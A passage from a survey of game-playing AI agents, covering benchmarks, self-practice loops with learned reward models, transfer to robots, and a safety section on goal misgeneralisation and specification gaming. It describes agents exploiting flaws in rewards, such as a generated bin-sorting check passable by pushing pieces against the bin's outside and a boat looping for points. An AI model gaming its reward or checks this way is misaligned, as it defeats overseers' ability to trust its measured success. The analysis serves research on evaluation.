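| Game-TARS-mini | Many games | 72.0 | 55.4 | 66.1 |

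The fairest comparison is between the 7-billion-parameter version of Game-TARS and HiSTEVE's controller, because both started from the same general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Game-TARS, which was trained on many games, did better at exploring and at using menus, where precise cursor control matters most. The two were about level in combat.

This is evidence against the idea that training on many games necessarily reduces precision. It doesn't prove that variety is harmless, because Game-TARS trained on far more data and the two groups ran their tests separately. Interference seems to depend on how researchers represent the controls and how much data they have. Game-TARS's randomly changed keys may have helped by making the network base its actions on what each control does.

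### When the game does not wait

Game-TARS was too slow to play the browser games in real time, so the researchers paused each game while the model computed its next action. NitroGen's tests used similar pauses.

Luo and colleagues report a test of how much pausing matters, using Gamer, the agent trained partly on Honkai: Star Rail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable general model. These are the average scores on four sets of games, with Gamer represented by an 8-billion-weight version:

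| Model | Game pauses | Game keeps running |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Gamer | 33.9 | 29.5 |

The general model fell from well ahead to well behind when it had no time to reason. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model that takes about 19 seconds to respond, showed the same pattern on a test called RealtimeBench. It beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games were paused, but averaged 1.5 points out of 100 when they were running, compared with 13.5 for the faster model.

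More reasoning can make an agent play worse, and not only because it takes time. *Game-TARS* compared versions of its agent that reasoned before every action, never reasoned, or reasoned only at important moments. Compared with never reasoning, reasoning before every action raised the score in the number puzzle 2048 from 445 to 986 but lowered it in Doom from 13.2 to 7.2. Part of the problem in Doom was that the agent sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already reached its goal, and stopped. Reasoning only at important moments scored 924 in 2048 and 11.5 in Doom, close to the best result in each game.

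### ARC-AGI-3: games with unfamiliar rules

SIMA 2 and Game-TARS were tested on new games, but familiar ideas still worked in most of them. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, turn-based games designed to be new to every player. Luo and colleagues explain that the games have no written instructions, so a model has to discover what its actions do, work out the goal and then reach it. Neither a human player nor a language model trained on most of the internet can rely on existing instructions for winning.

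The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that people could solve all the games. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model at the launch in March scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that gives it the state of the game, carries out its actions and determines how much of the earlier play it can see.

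Both scores are for the same model on the same day. The standard harness treats every company's models the same way, so 62.7% is the better figure for comparing them. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long history. It makes sense that these features matter so much in these games, because the model's weights don't change as it plays, and whatever it discovers about the rules has to stay in that history or in its notes. Memory also made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra in the Minecraft experiments by Su's group.

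Even the lower score is strong evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules, which earlier results in Minecraft could not establish. But the foundation has published sample games, so developers can train models on this type of puzzle even though they haven't seen the ones in the test. The games are also small, with simple graphics, and nothing happens while the model thinks. The results from games that keep running are a good reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra could do the same in a fast 3D game.

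A smaller experiment examined how much training on other games helps when the rules are new. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes world models trained on between 2 and 20 games and tested on five others. A prediction counted as correct only if every cell in the next frame was right. Before receiving any data from the new games, no model predicted more than 3% of frames correctly, however many games it had trained on.

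The researchers then trained each model further on 1,000 recorded steps of people playing the new games. After this, the model first trained on two games predicted 26.8% of frames exactly, and the model first trained on 20 predicted 35.3%. Training on more games had made the new rules easier to learn from a small amount of play, though it had not taught the models those rules in advance.

Variety also seemed to matter more than the amount of play from each game. With a similar total amount of data, a model trained on two recordings from each of 20 games reached 34.0%, while one trained on all the recordings from four games reached 29.2%. The researchers pretrained each model only once and developed their method for the further training using the same five games, so a difference of this size might not hold up elsewhere.

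## Agents that set and score their own practice

The world models in that last experiment learned the new games from recordings of people playing them. An agent could instead practise by itself, but reinforcement learning needs tasks and a reward that reflects how well each attempt went, and an open-ended world supplies neither. For SIMA 2's training games, people suggested most of the tasks and programmers wrote code to check the attempts, which would be slow to repeat for every new game.

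Researchers have therefore used foundation models, which are large pretrained networks such as GPT-4 and Gemini, to set tasks and score attempts. Voyager was an early example, though its practice never changed GPT-4's weights. Other systems use the tasks they set themselves to train the network that acts.

### Tasks that are learnable and interesting

Most tasks picked at random make poor practice, because the agent either always fails or always succeeds. One remedy is to favour tasks on which its success rate is changing. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, measure this "learning progress" with two running averages. Each time they test the agent on a task and find a success rate *s*, they update

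$$p_{\text{recent}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{recent}} + \eta s, \qquad p_{\text{gradual}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{gradual}} + \eta\,p_{\text{recent}}$$

$$\text{learning progress} = \left|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\right|$$

where η controls how fast the averages move and *f* magnifies differences between low success rates. The second average lags behind the first, so a gap opens when the agent begins to master a task and closes once its success rate settles. A gap also opens when the agent is forgetting a task, which then gets more practice.

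An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress alone can still waste time. Once it can collect two pieces of wood, it can learn to collect three, then four, without becoming much more capable. Zhang's group therefore gave a language model a list of what the agent already did well and asked which other tasks people would find interesting. They multiplied the weight of each task the model judged boring by 0.001, so the agent practised it about once for every thousand times it practised an equally learnable, interesting one.

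They tested the method in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a larger number of the same item, and 1,023 that counted as failures whatever the agent did. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 tasks in this version. In AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen, the number of tasks was unlimited, so GPT-4 invented them and specified in code what the kitchen should look like after each step. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs, where "learned" means a success rate of at least 20% in the first two worlds and 60% in the kitchen:

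| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Crafter, interesting and boring | Crafter, interesting only | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, the OMNI agent also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, despite hardly practising them. This is transfer to new tasks within one game, but it is mild, since an agent that can collect wood has little more to learn to collect five pieces.

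The language model did almost as well as a perfect list of the interesting tasks. But the researchers had decided what counted as boring, and their prompt included examples of interesting choices, so the test shows that the model agreed with a fairly simple rule. The kitchen result is also harder to interpret, because GPT-4 proposed tasks like picking up a knife, while the randomly generated ones could have up to ten stages. Part of the gap between 13 and 2 may come from easier tasks.

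In these experiments the language model helped choose the tasks, but ordinary code checked the state of the world to determine whether the agent had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues expected problems from training a system to maximise the model's judgement of what is interesting. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Generating the world along with the task

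OMNI's agents practised in worlds that people had built. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), language models also wrote the worlds, as Python programs for a physics simulator.

The system keeps an archive of tasks that its agents have completed or failed. A language model reads several similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one in words. It then writes code that places the objects, moves them, gives rewards and ends the attempt. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to fix the code. The system also discards tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.

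DreamerV3 then trains a simulated robot on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already completed. In one run, robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system generated a bridge with both. After more training, the policy for the moving bridge learned to cross the combined one. Another robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the pushing. The robots in this run completed 16 tasks and failed six.

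The language model also writes a separate function to test for success. For a task such as running forwards, the reward might depend on speed at every moment, while the success test only checks whether the robot got far enough. Faldor and colleagues argue that this makes the success test harder to exploit, because the robot does not train on it.

That protection is weaker when the reward function and the success test share a mistake. In one generated task, a robot has to sort bricks, metal and planks into bins on a building site. The code makes each bin a solid block and marks a piece as placed if the robot has touched it and the piece is touching the right bin. A robot could therefore succeed by pushing each piece against the outside of its bin and returning to its starting point. The success test would not detect this, because it reads the markers that the reward function sets. The flaw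 did not affect the results, because the task came from a longer run that only generated tasks, and no robot trained on it.

In a study with 50 people, participants' judgements matched the automatic success tests 72.7% of the time. The researchers had also tried vision-language models as judges, but found them too inaccurate in early tests.

The OMNI-EPIC run produced a separate policy for each task, and the researchers did not test whether these policies worked on other tasks. The run is therefore evidence that language models can produce a varied series of practice tasks, but not that practicing them creates a generalist agent.

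### How SIMA 2 practises

By late 2025, the SIMA Team was using a vision-language model to judge SIMA 2's practice, so that the agent could improve in games for which nobody had recorded human play or written rewards. Jeff Clune, a senior author of both OMNI papers, was on the team.

The practice loop uses three models based on Gemini:

1. The task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it should be able to carry out from there.
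2. SIMA 2 attempts the task with keyboard and mouse.
3. The reward model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

The task setter can also receive the results of recent tests and concentrate on weak skills. The reward model scores the agent against a written rubric, without access to the game's internal state. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the rubric until its scores matched people's preferences on a small set of paired recordings.

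### Practice in ASKA

The team first tested the loop in ASKA, the Viking game left out of SIMA 2's training. To measure improvement separately from task choice, the team replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening a workshop hut's menu.

At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks, but after several rounds of practice it did so on all of them. Its average score also exceeded that of people with at least several hours' experience of ASKA. The same reward model scored their recordings.

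This is a large improvement, but it does not show transfer to new tasks, because the team tested the agent on the tasks it had practised. A score above 50 on every task also does not necessarily mean that the agent succeeded at every attempt. The rubric penalises unnecessary actions, which may favour the agent in the comparison with people. An experienced player could lose points for looking around on the way to the berries.

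The team then brought back the task setter and told it to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering, crafting and building. ASKA's crafting menu is very different from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with it at first. The task setter kept setting crafting tasks until the agent learned to craft.

To test the effect of this practice, people started a new game and instructed the agent step by step through ASKA's technology tree. It built a shelter within an hour and got much further than SIMA 1 or the version of SIMA 2 that hadn't practiced. All its practice in ASKA came from its own attempts, although its starting skills came largely from recordings of people playing other games.

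### Practice in generated scenes

The team also ran the loop in scenes from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model that turns a text description or an image into a place the agent can move around in. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, mainly finding things, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team then tested it in natural scenes it had not practised in, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom.

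Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The gains on natural tasks are better evidence of transfer, because the agent used the same weights in scenes that looked very different from the urban ones. But the tasks in both groups mostly involved navigation, and Genie 3 generated all the scenes. A 25-point gain can also turn a failure into a success (40 to 65) or leave it a failure (20 to 45).

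Practice in generated worlds can also be hard to check. A scene invented by Genie 3 has no original to compare it with, and no list of objects that a program could use to confirm that the agent had reached a target such as a mushroom. Dreamer 4 practised inside its own world model, but its developers could then test it in the real Minecraft.

The scenes also don't last long enough for the kind of practice that led to the shelter in ASKA. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that they stay consistent for around a minute. Genie 4, which DeepMind announced in October 2026, extends this to as much as two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. According to News.at's *Genie 4*, DeepMind acknowledges that objects can still change in longer sessions and that readable text remains a problem. The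 text problem would make it hard to use the on-screen text checks that work in commercial games.

### One model trains and grades the agent

The reward model that SIMA 2 trained on also produced its scores on the fixed ASKA tasks and in the Genie 3 scenes, which raises the same concern as using MineCLIP both to train and to score agents. If the reward model tended to accept an attempt when the rain collector filled the middle of the screen, training would reward the agent for stopping where it had a good view of the collector, even if it was too far away.

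Write the average score as the true quality of the attempts, *Q*, plus the reward model's error, *e*. The measured improvement is then

$$\text{score}_{\text{after}} - \text{score}_{\text{before}} = \left(Q_{\text{after}} - Q_{\text{before}}\right) + \left(e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}}\right)$$

A reward model that always scores ten points too high does not affect this comparison, because the error cancels out. But the error could grow during training, which favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores higher than it should. The human players were not trained on the reward model's scores, so even a perfectly consistent reward model could make the agent look better than them.

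A reward model's errors matter most when a skill is new. If an agent succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts, and the reward model judged 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, it would pass nine successes and nine failures, so half of its success labels would be wrong. If the agent succeeded in 50 attempts, the same reward model would pass 45 successes and five failures, and only a tenth of those labels would be wrong. The success labels therefore become more reliable as the agent improves, provided that training has not made failures that look like successes more common.

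The task setter cannot be relied on to correct these errors. It is also a Gemini model, so it may make some of the same errors as the reward model. It also uses the reward model's results to choose which skills need practice, so it may stop assigning practice in a skill that the reward model wrongly passed.

The shelter is much better evidence because building it does not depend on a score. An agent that had only learned to get high scores from the reward model would be unlikely to get through an hour of gathering and crafting, where each step needs materials from the one before. The improvement in ASKA is therefore unlikely to be entirely an artefact of the scoring. But people chose the steps and could respond to what the agent did, so the test shows less about whether it could progress by itself. A success rate over many new games, with the same instructions for each version of the agent,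 would show more clearly how reliable it had become.

The SIMA Team already has much of what it needs for an independent check. It could apply its on-screen text checks and human ratings to recordings from before and after the practice, without telling the raters which were which. The tasks should include some the agent never practised. Several separate training runs would show how much of the gain was luck.

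Raters should also look at the attempts that the reward model passed. If they agreed with 90% of its passes before training but only 60% afterwards, the agent would have learned to exploit the reward model's errors. If agreement held steady or rose, the reported gains would be much more convincing. These human ratings are the most practical check for the Genie 3 scenes, where no program can look up the answer.

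## From games to robots and photorealistic scenes

The SIMA Team hopes that skills its agent learns in virtual worlds will eventually carry over to robots. This depends on whether training on games makes a system better at acting in the physical world.

As with transfer between games, only reusing trained weights can test this claim. Robotics researchers also borrow methods from game research, but borrowing a method does not transfer any skill from the game to the robot. According to the survey *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* (2026), the robot model GR00T N1 learns from videos of people handling objects by filling in the missing actions, much as Video PreTraining did for Minecraft.

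To test whether game-trained weights help, researchers need two copies of the same model, one trained on games and one not. Both copies then get the same robot training, so any difference between them comes from the game training.

### D2E: recording and labelling desktop play

For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that records a computer's screen along with the exact time of every key press and mouse movement. In one month, 14 people used it to record 335 hours of play in 31 games. A robot dataset of similar size took a year to collect and involved 50 people at 13 institutions. The researchers trained their models on 259 hours from 20 of the games, including the farming game Stardew Valley and the shooter Apex Legends.

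They then trained one inverse dynamics model on all 20 games, so that it could label online video with the players' likely actions. It started from InternVL3-1B, a vision-language model with about a billion weights. For each action, the model estimates

$$p(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, o_{\le t+\tau})$$

from all the earlier actions and every screen image up to a time τ after the action. Even a very short look ahead makes a large difference. With τ = 0, keyboard accuracy averaged 39% across six of the training games. With τ = 100 milliseconds, it averaged 73%.

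Choi's group also tested the model on two games it had not trained on, the shooter Battlefield 6 and a 2D adventure, Ogu and the Secret Forest. These are the keyboard accuracies in per cent:

| Labelling model | Battlefield 6 | Ogu |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialist model, trained on the test game | 62.4 | 11.7 |
| General model, no further training | 47.8 | 27.8 |
| General model, given a short labelled example first | 52.6 | 28.0 |
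| General model, fine-tuned on the test game | 58.6 | 26.9 |

The general model did better than the specialist in Ogu but still got most key events wrong. In Battlefield 6 it did worse than the specialist, although the paper's text gives its accuracy as 63% and describes it as matching or slightly beating the specialist. The 63% may have been confused with the results for vertical mouse movement, which are all close to 63.

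The measure divides time into 50-millisecond intervals and counts a key press labelled one interval late as two errors, so the percentages may understate how useful the labels are. The short example also helped the model adjust to the player's mouse sensitivity. The size of the predicted movements was off by a factor of more than three without the example, but by only 5% to 7% with it.

The researchers used the model to label 1,055 hours of YouTube video, all from the 20 games it had trained on. Its weak results on unseen games therefore have no bearing on the robot experiments.

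### What game training added

Choi and colleagues trained two versions of InternVL3-1B on games. They trained the first on the 259 hours of recorded play, and the second on the labelled YouTube video and then the same recordings. They then fine-tuned both versions, and the original model, on demonstrations of robot tasks.

Three of the tests were simulations. LIBERO and Meta-World involve handling objects with a robot arm, while CANVAS involves finding a route, sometimes with misleading instructions. The fourth test used a real robot arm, the SO101. These are the success rates in per cent:

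| Test | No game training | Recorded play | Labelled video and recorded play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO, long tasks | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| LIBERO, average of the three other sets | 95.0 | 97.6 | 93.9 |
| LIBERO, all four sets | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Meta-World | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Real arm | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The gain on LIBERO's long tasks is much too large to be luck in the test, and it accounts for most of the overall improvement on LIBERO. It is less clear whether the model learned something from games that it could use with a robot arm. In robot training, the original model made little progress for about the first 1,000 of 15,000 steps, whereas the game-trained one improved immediately. The original model might have caught up with longer training, and it received no extra training to match the game training. A useful control would be a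 model trained on the same recordings with the actions shuffled. If that model did just as well, the link between what players saw and what they did would not explain the gain.

The paper's abstract reports 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS for "our 1B-parameter model", but the two scores come from different versions. Adding the labelled video lowered the LIBERO score by 4.4 points, and recorded play alone did not improve the CANVAS score. Choi's group suggests that handling objects requires precise human examples, while navigation benefits more from variety. That may be true, but reporting the better version for each test makes the method look more reliable than it was.

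The CANVAS gain could also be due to chance. The published percentages match 150 attempts per model, with 113 successes for the original and 125 for the best version. A 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 percentage point worse to 17 percentage points better. Most of the gain came from two settings with misleading instructions, an orchard and a pavement.

The test on the real arm provides even weaker evidence. Each model made 30 attempts at a single task, picking up a blue cube and putting it in a white box. The original model succeeded 21 times and each game-trained version 24 times. The interval for that difference runs from 12 percentage points worse to 31 better, so the test can't confirm Choi and colleagues' claim that the training transferred to real hardware.

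They also stress that their small model matched or beat much larger ones, such as OpenVLA, which has seven billion weights and scored 76.5% on LIBERO. But their original model already scored 84.8% without any game training, so games can't be the reason it beat OpenVLA. They trained it with a newer recipe from an improved version of OpenVLA that scored 97.1%.

### A cooking game and a real robot

*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026) builds on D2E but starts from InternVLA-A1.5, a model designed for robots. It compares the public model with a game-trained copy on all four LIBERO sets, giving both the same robot training afterward. This comparison is more useful to robot developers, who would normally start from such a model, but it is still limited to simulation.

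Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Gameplay to Policy*, ran a larger test on a real robot. They built a virtual-reality cooking game that people play with their bare hands, and recorded ten hours of play. The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with a simple gripper, which could not copy a player's finger movements. The researchers therefore extracted only where the player took hold of an object and where the hand went next. They express the hand's change of position as

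$$d = R_c^{\top}\left(p_r - p_c\right)$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> and *R*<sub>c</sub> are the palm's position and orientation when it makes contact, and *p*<sub>r</sub> is its position near the end of the grasp. Multiplying by *R*<sub>c</sub><sup>⊤</sup> describes the movement from the hand's own point of view, so the description does not depend on where the player was standing or looking.

A network learned to predict the contact point and the next movement from a single image, and the robot's policy received these predictions as additional input. The researchers trained both networks on ten demonstrations per task. The tasks were moving an object, pouring and using a tool, with 20 attempts at each.

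The robot succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts with the game-trained network, 28 with the same network but no game training, and 30 without the network. The difference between the first two results isolates the effect of the game training, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 38 percentage points in favour of that training. In simulation, the method outperformed a policy without the network by 10.0 points with five demonstrations per task, but by only 4.3 points with 50. The game data seems to help most when robot data is scarce.

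This is better evidence than the SO101 test, but for a narrower claim. The game was designed to record people handling objects, and the robot's tasks used the same kinds of movement. The network had learned where to grasp things rather than how to play a game. The result is a good reason to collect more data in virtual reality, but robot developers can learn little from it about the value of Minecraft or Apex Legends.

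Neither of these real-robot experiments establishes that training on ordinary video games improves a robot's performance. Choi and colleagues used ordinary games but made too few attempts on the real arm, while Li's group ran a better-controlled test but used a specialised game. Researchers may also be less likely to publish failed attempts at this kind of transfer, which would make the published results look too positive.

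Even if games help, practice closer to the robot's actual job may help more. In *From Human Videos to Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation Data* (2026), a robot with two dexterous hands learned to pour water, sweep into a dustpan and clean a plate. Trained on 20 real demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts (30.0%). When it trained on 120 simulated demonstrations per task before the real ones, it succeeded in 19 of 30 (63.3%). The robots and tasks differ too much to compare the size of this gain with those from games, but developers with a limited budget would have good reason to try simulating the task first.

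### SIMA 2 in scenes that look real

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic scenes, though the agent has not controlled a robot. Genie 3, the world model in which the agent later practised, generated the scenes. Before that practice, having trained only in games and research environments, SIMA 2 could navigate to particular points of interest in a range of city and nature scenes. Each scene was newly generated, so the agent could not have memorised its layout.

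The team presents this as a qualitative demonstration and gives no success rate. The demonstration is evidence that the agent can move around in scenes that don't look like a game. As in the held-out games, Gemini's pretraining probably helped. The controls were also familiar, since Genie 3 takes keyboard and mouse input, like the games SIMA 2 had trained on.

A photorealistic scene still lacks most of what makes robotics difficult. Genie 3 generates pictures in response to key presses. The agent has no body to keep balanced, feels no weight or resistance, and cannot break anything of value. If it walks into a table, the model only has to produce a plausible next image, even if a real table would behave differently. Genie 3 also has to generate a view again when the agent turns back to it, so details may have changed in ways they wouldn't in a real room.

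The SIMA Team calls the demonstration a proof of concept and suggests that a similar agent might one day control a real robot by keyboard and mouse. That seems most plausible for a robot that drives around and looks at things while other software controls its motors. Recognising a red door, understanding an instruction to go to it and steering around obstacles are similar problems in a game and in a building.

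### Harder and easier than a game

Handling objects is harder to learn from games. In most games, a character picks up an axe when the player presses a key, and the player doesn't control the grip. A robot has to control where its fingers go and how hard they squeeze, often using touch as well as sight. Recorded gameplay contains no information about these forces. Even videos of real hands may not be enough, since *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* warns that the compressed descriptions of movement that models learn from video can lose information about fingertip contact and the physical effects of an action.

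A robot also has a different body, so a game-trained model can't control it with key presses and mouse movements. For LIBERO, Choi's group gave the model a new output stage for arm movements, which it had to learn from robot demonstrations. The model's way of processing images and instructions could carry over, but not its skill with the keyboard and mouse.

Failure is also far more harmful outside a game. The Gemini 4 Argon team lost only time and items when its characters died, but a robot that failed as often could injure someone or wreck itself.

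Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, is open-minded about SIMA 2's usefulness for robotics. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes him saying that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games." He also called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode".

The robot experiments show fairly clearly how the real world is harder than games. But it may be easier in that the laws of physics are the same in every building, while each new game can change how far a character jumps or what a button does. Many household jobs are also slower than a fight in Valheim, and a robot that is unsure what to do can often stop and ask.

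## Safety of agents whose tasks cannot be listed

People could ask a household robot, or an agent in Minecraft, to do things its developers never thought of. Testers can try only a sample of these tasks, so any claim that the agent is safe is partly about tasks nobody has tested.

### Three hundred tasks without a failure

Suppose a tester gives an agent 300 tasks and it does no harm in any of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 tasks cleanly only about 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below

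$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

A 1% limit on the rate of harm is only modest reassurance, because an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks could still do harm in about 100 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

A bigger problem is that the limit holds only for tasks drawn the same way as the test tasks. Suppose an agent damages a village every time it builds beside one. If one test task in 1,000 involves building beside a village, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none. The tester would then correctly conclude that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of tasks drawn this way. But if a tenth of users' requests involve building beside a village, the agent will do damage in a tenth of its work.

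Testers can also search for tasks likely to cause failures. This finds failures sooner, but the results don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Agents that set their own tasks, as Voyager and SIMA 2 do, are harder to test because nobody knows in advance what they will choose. If practice also changes the agent's weights, earlier test results may not apply to the updated agent.

The choice of test matters in practice. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 sets of safety tests and ran twelve models on four of them. They measured how well the four rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.10, while four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25. Four tests is a small number, and models with similar scores can easily swap places by chance,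 but there was no sign that a model ranked as safe on one test would also rank as safe on another.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one intended in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

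The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by getting the coin. But in training, going right always led to the coin, so the agent earned the same reward whether it learned to get the coin or to go right. Going right was apparently easier to learn.

To separate this from simple incompetence, Langosco's group compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour τ, the sequence of situations and actions in a game:

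$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the behaviour if the agent is pursuing a goal *R*, averaged over possible goals. The second is its probability under policies *d* that pursue no goal. The weights η reflect how plausible each goal or policy is beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward in the new setting is low but the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. This definition includes an agent that dodges every enemy on its way past the coin, but not one that jumps into lava at random. The researchers calculated these probabilities only in a simple grid world. In CoinRun, they inferred the agent's goal from what it did.

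Success rates can hide the problem, because coins often lie on the way to the end of a level and an agent can collect many of them without seeking them. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could have come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco's group used a similar check, measuring how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin.

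More varied training made agents pursue the coin much more reliably, even when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where the goal was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco's agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

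Varied training levels don't help if the feature that matters stays the same. The standard agent in the 2023 experiment trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin on the right. Minecraft's random maps have the same limitation, because they vary the landscape but leave much else unchanged. The researchers could fix the problem in CoinRun because they knew to vary the coin's position. In an open-ended world, nobody can list all the features that happened to accompany success in training.

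Another of Langosco's experiments is closer to crafting. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. An agent trained on Minecraft's technology tree could go on gathering a material that was scarce in training but is no longer needed.

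### Rewards that miss the point

The reward itself can also be wrong, which allows specification gaming, where an agent meets a goal's literal terms but not its purpose. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found it could loop forever collecting power-ups worth bonus points, which raised its score significantly, but it never finished the race.

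Goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming require different tests. Moving the coin in CoinRun exposes the wrong goal because the agent's score falls. Running the CoastRunners agent on more courses with the same scoring might only make it look better, so the tester needs a separate measure, such as whether the boat crosses the finishing line.

Learned reward models can also have loopholes that an agent could exploit. People can read a reward written in code and look for loopholes, but they can't do this with MineCLIP or the Gemini model that scores SIMA 2's practice, because what earns a high score depends on the weights of a large network.

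When a learned model scores an agent's behaviour, training can reinforce behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly, including kinds of behaviour on which nobody has checked the model. This is hard to avoid in an open-ended world, where designers need a learned model because they can't write a check for every task, and people can't confirm that the model's scores are right on every task either.

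There is little measured evidence of either failure in Minecraft-like worlds. In the run where Gemini agents killed the dragon, neither the Observer nor the review of sampled logs found specification gaming. But the agents' general instructions prohibited exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation, and the goal was an event that the server recorded automatically. One run with a clear goal and an explicit warning is weak evidence of how often such agents would exploit a vaguer goal.

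That run also shows that specification gaming can be hard to define. The agents jumped to their deaths to get home and reset a stuck dragon, and they read parts of the dragon's internal state that human players can't see. The researchers permitted any means within the rules of Survival mode, and human players use the same jump, but a stricter designer might have called either behavior a loophole.

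### BASALT: Minecraft tasks that people judge

BASALT, the Minecraft contest judged by people, addressed this problem by giving agents no programmed reward. Its proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), argues that people can change their feedback as they come to understand a task better, which a fixed reward doesn't allow. Agents in BASALT need the feedback to work out what the task is, because the organisers never wrote a reward. According to a later paper, *BEDD* (2023), feedback is not essential for this in most other tests of learning from feedback.

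The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a village house. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives the full instructions from the second contest, held in 2022. The agent had to make a "beautiful" waterfall and then move to a good spot for a picture of it. The pen had to hold at least two animals of the same kind, have a gate and stand next to a house. While building it, the agent was not to harm the village, for example by taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, or attacking villagers.

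A programmer could check for a gate, but would have trouble writing a check for a house that suits the style of its village. The organisers instead showed people videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and asked which had done better. A system called TrueSkill turned these choices into a rating *x* for each agent. To combine the four tasks, the organisers used

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

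where μ and σ are the average and the spread of all the ratings for that task. Setting the denominator to at least 1 prevents tiny differences from looking large when all the agents behave alike. The score is relative to the other entrants, so it doesn't say how often an agent succeeded, and scores from different years are not comparable.

In the first contest, in 2021, about 300 people registered and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, trained one network on about 82,000 labelled images to recognise things like caves and animals, and another to copy how people moved around. Hand-written rules controlled much of the agent's other behaviour. The best agents were still far less reliable than people at finding a cave, and no team made much progress on the house-building task.

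None of the top teams used feedback that people gave during training, although the contest allowed up to ten hours of it. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, did try a reward model based on comparisons. A model of this kind learns a reward *r* for each clip so that

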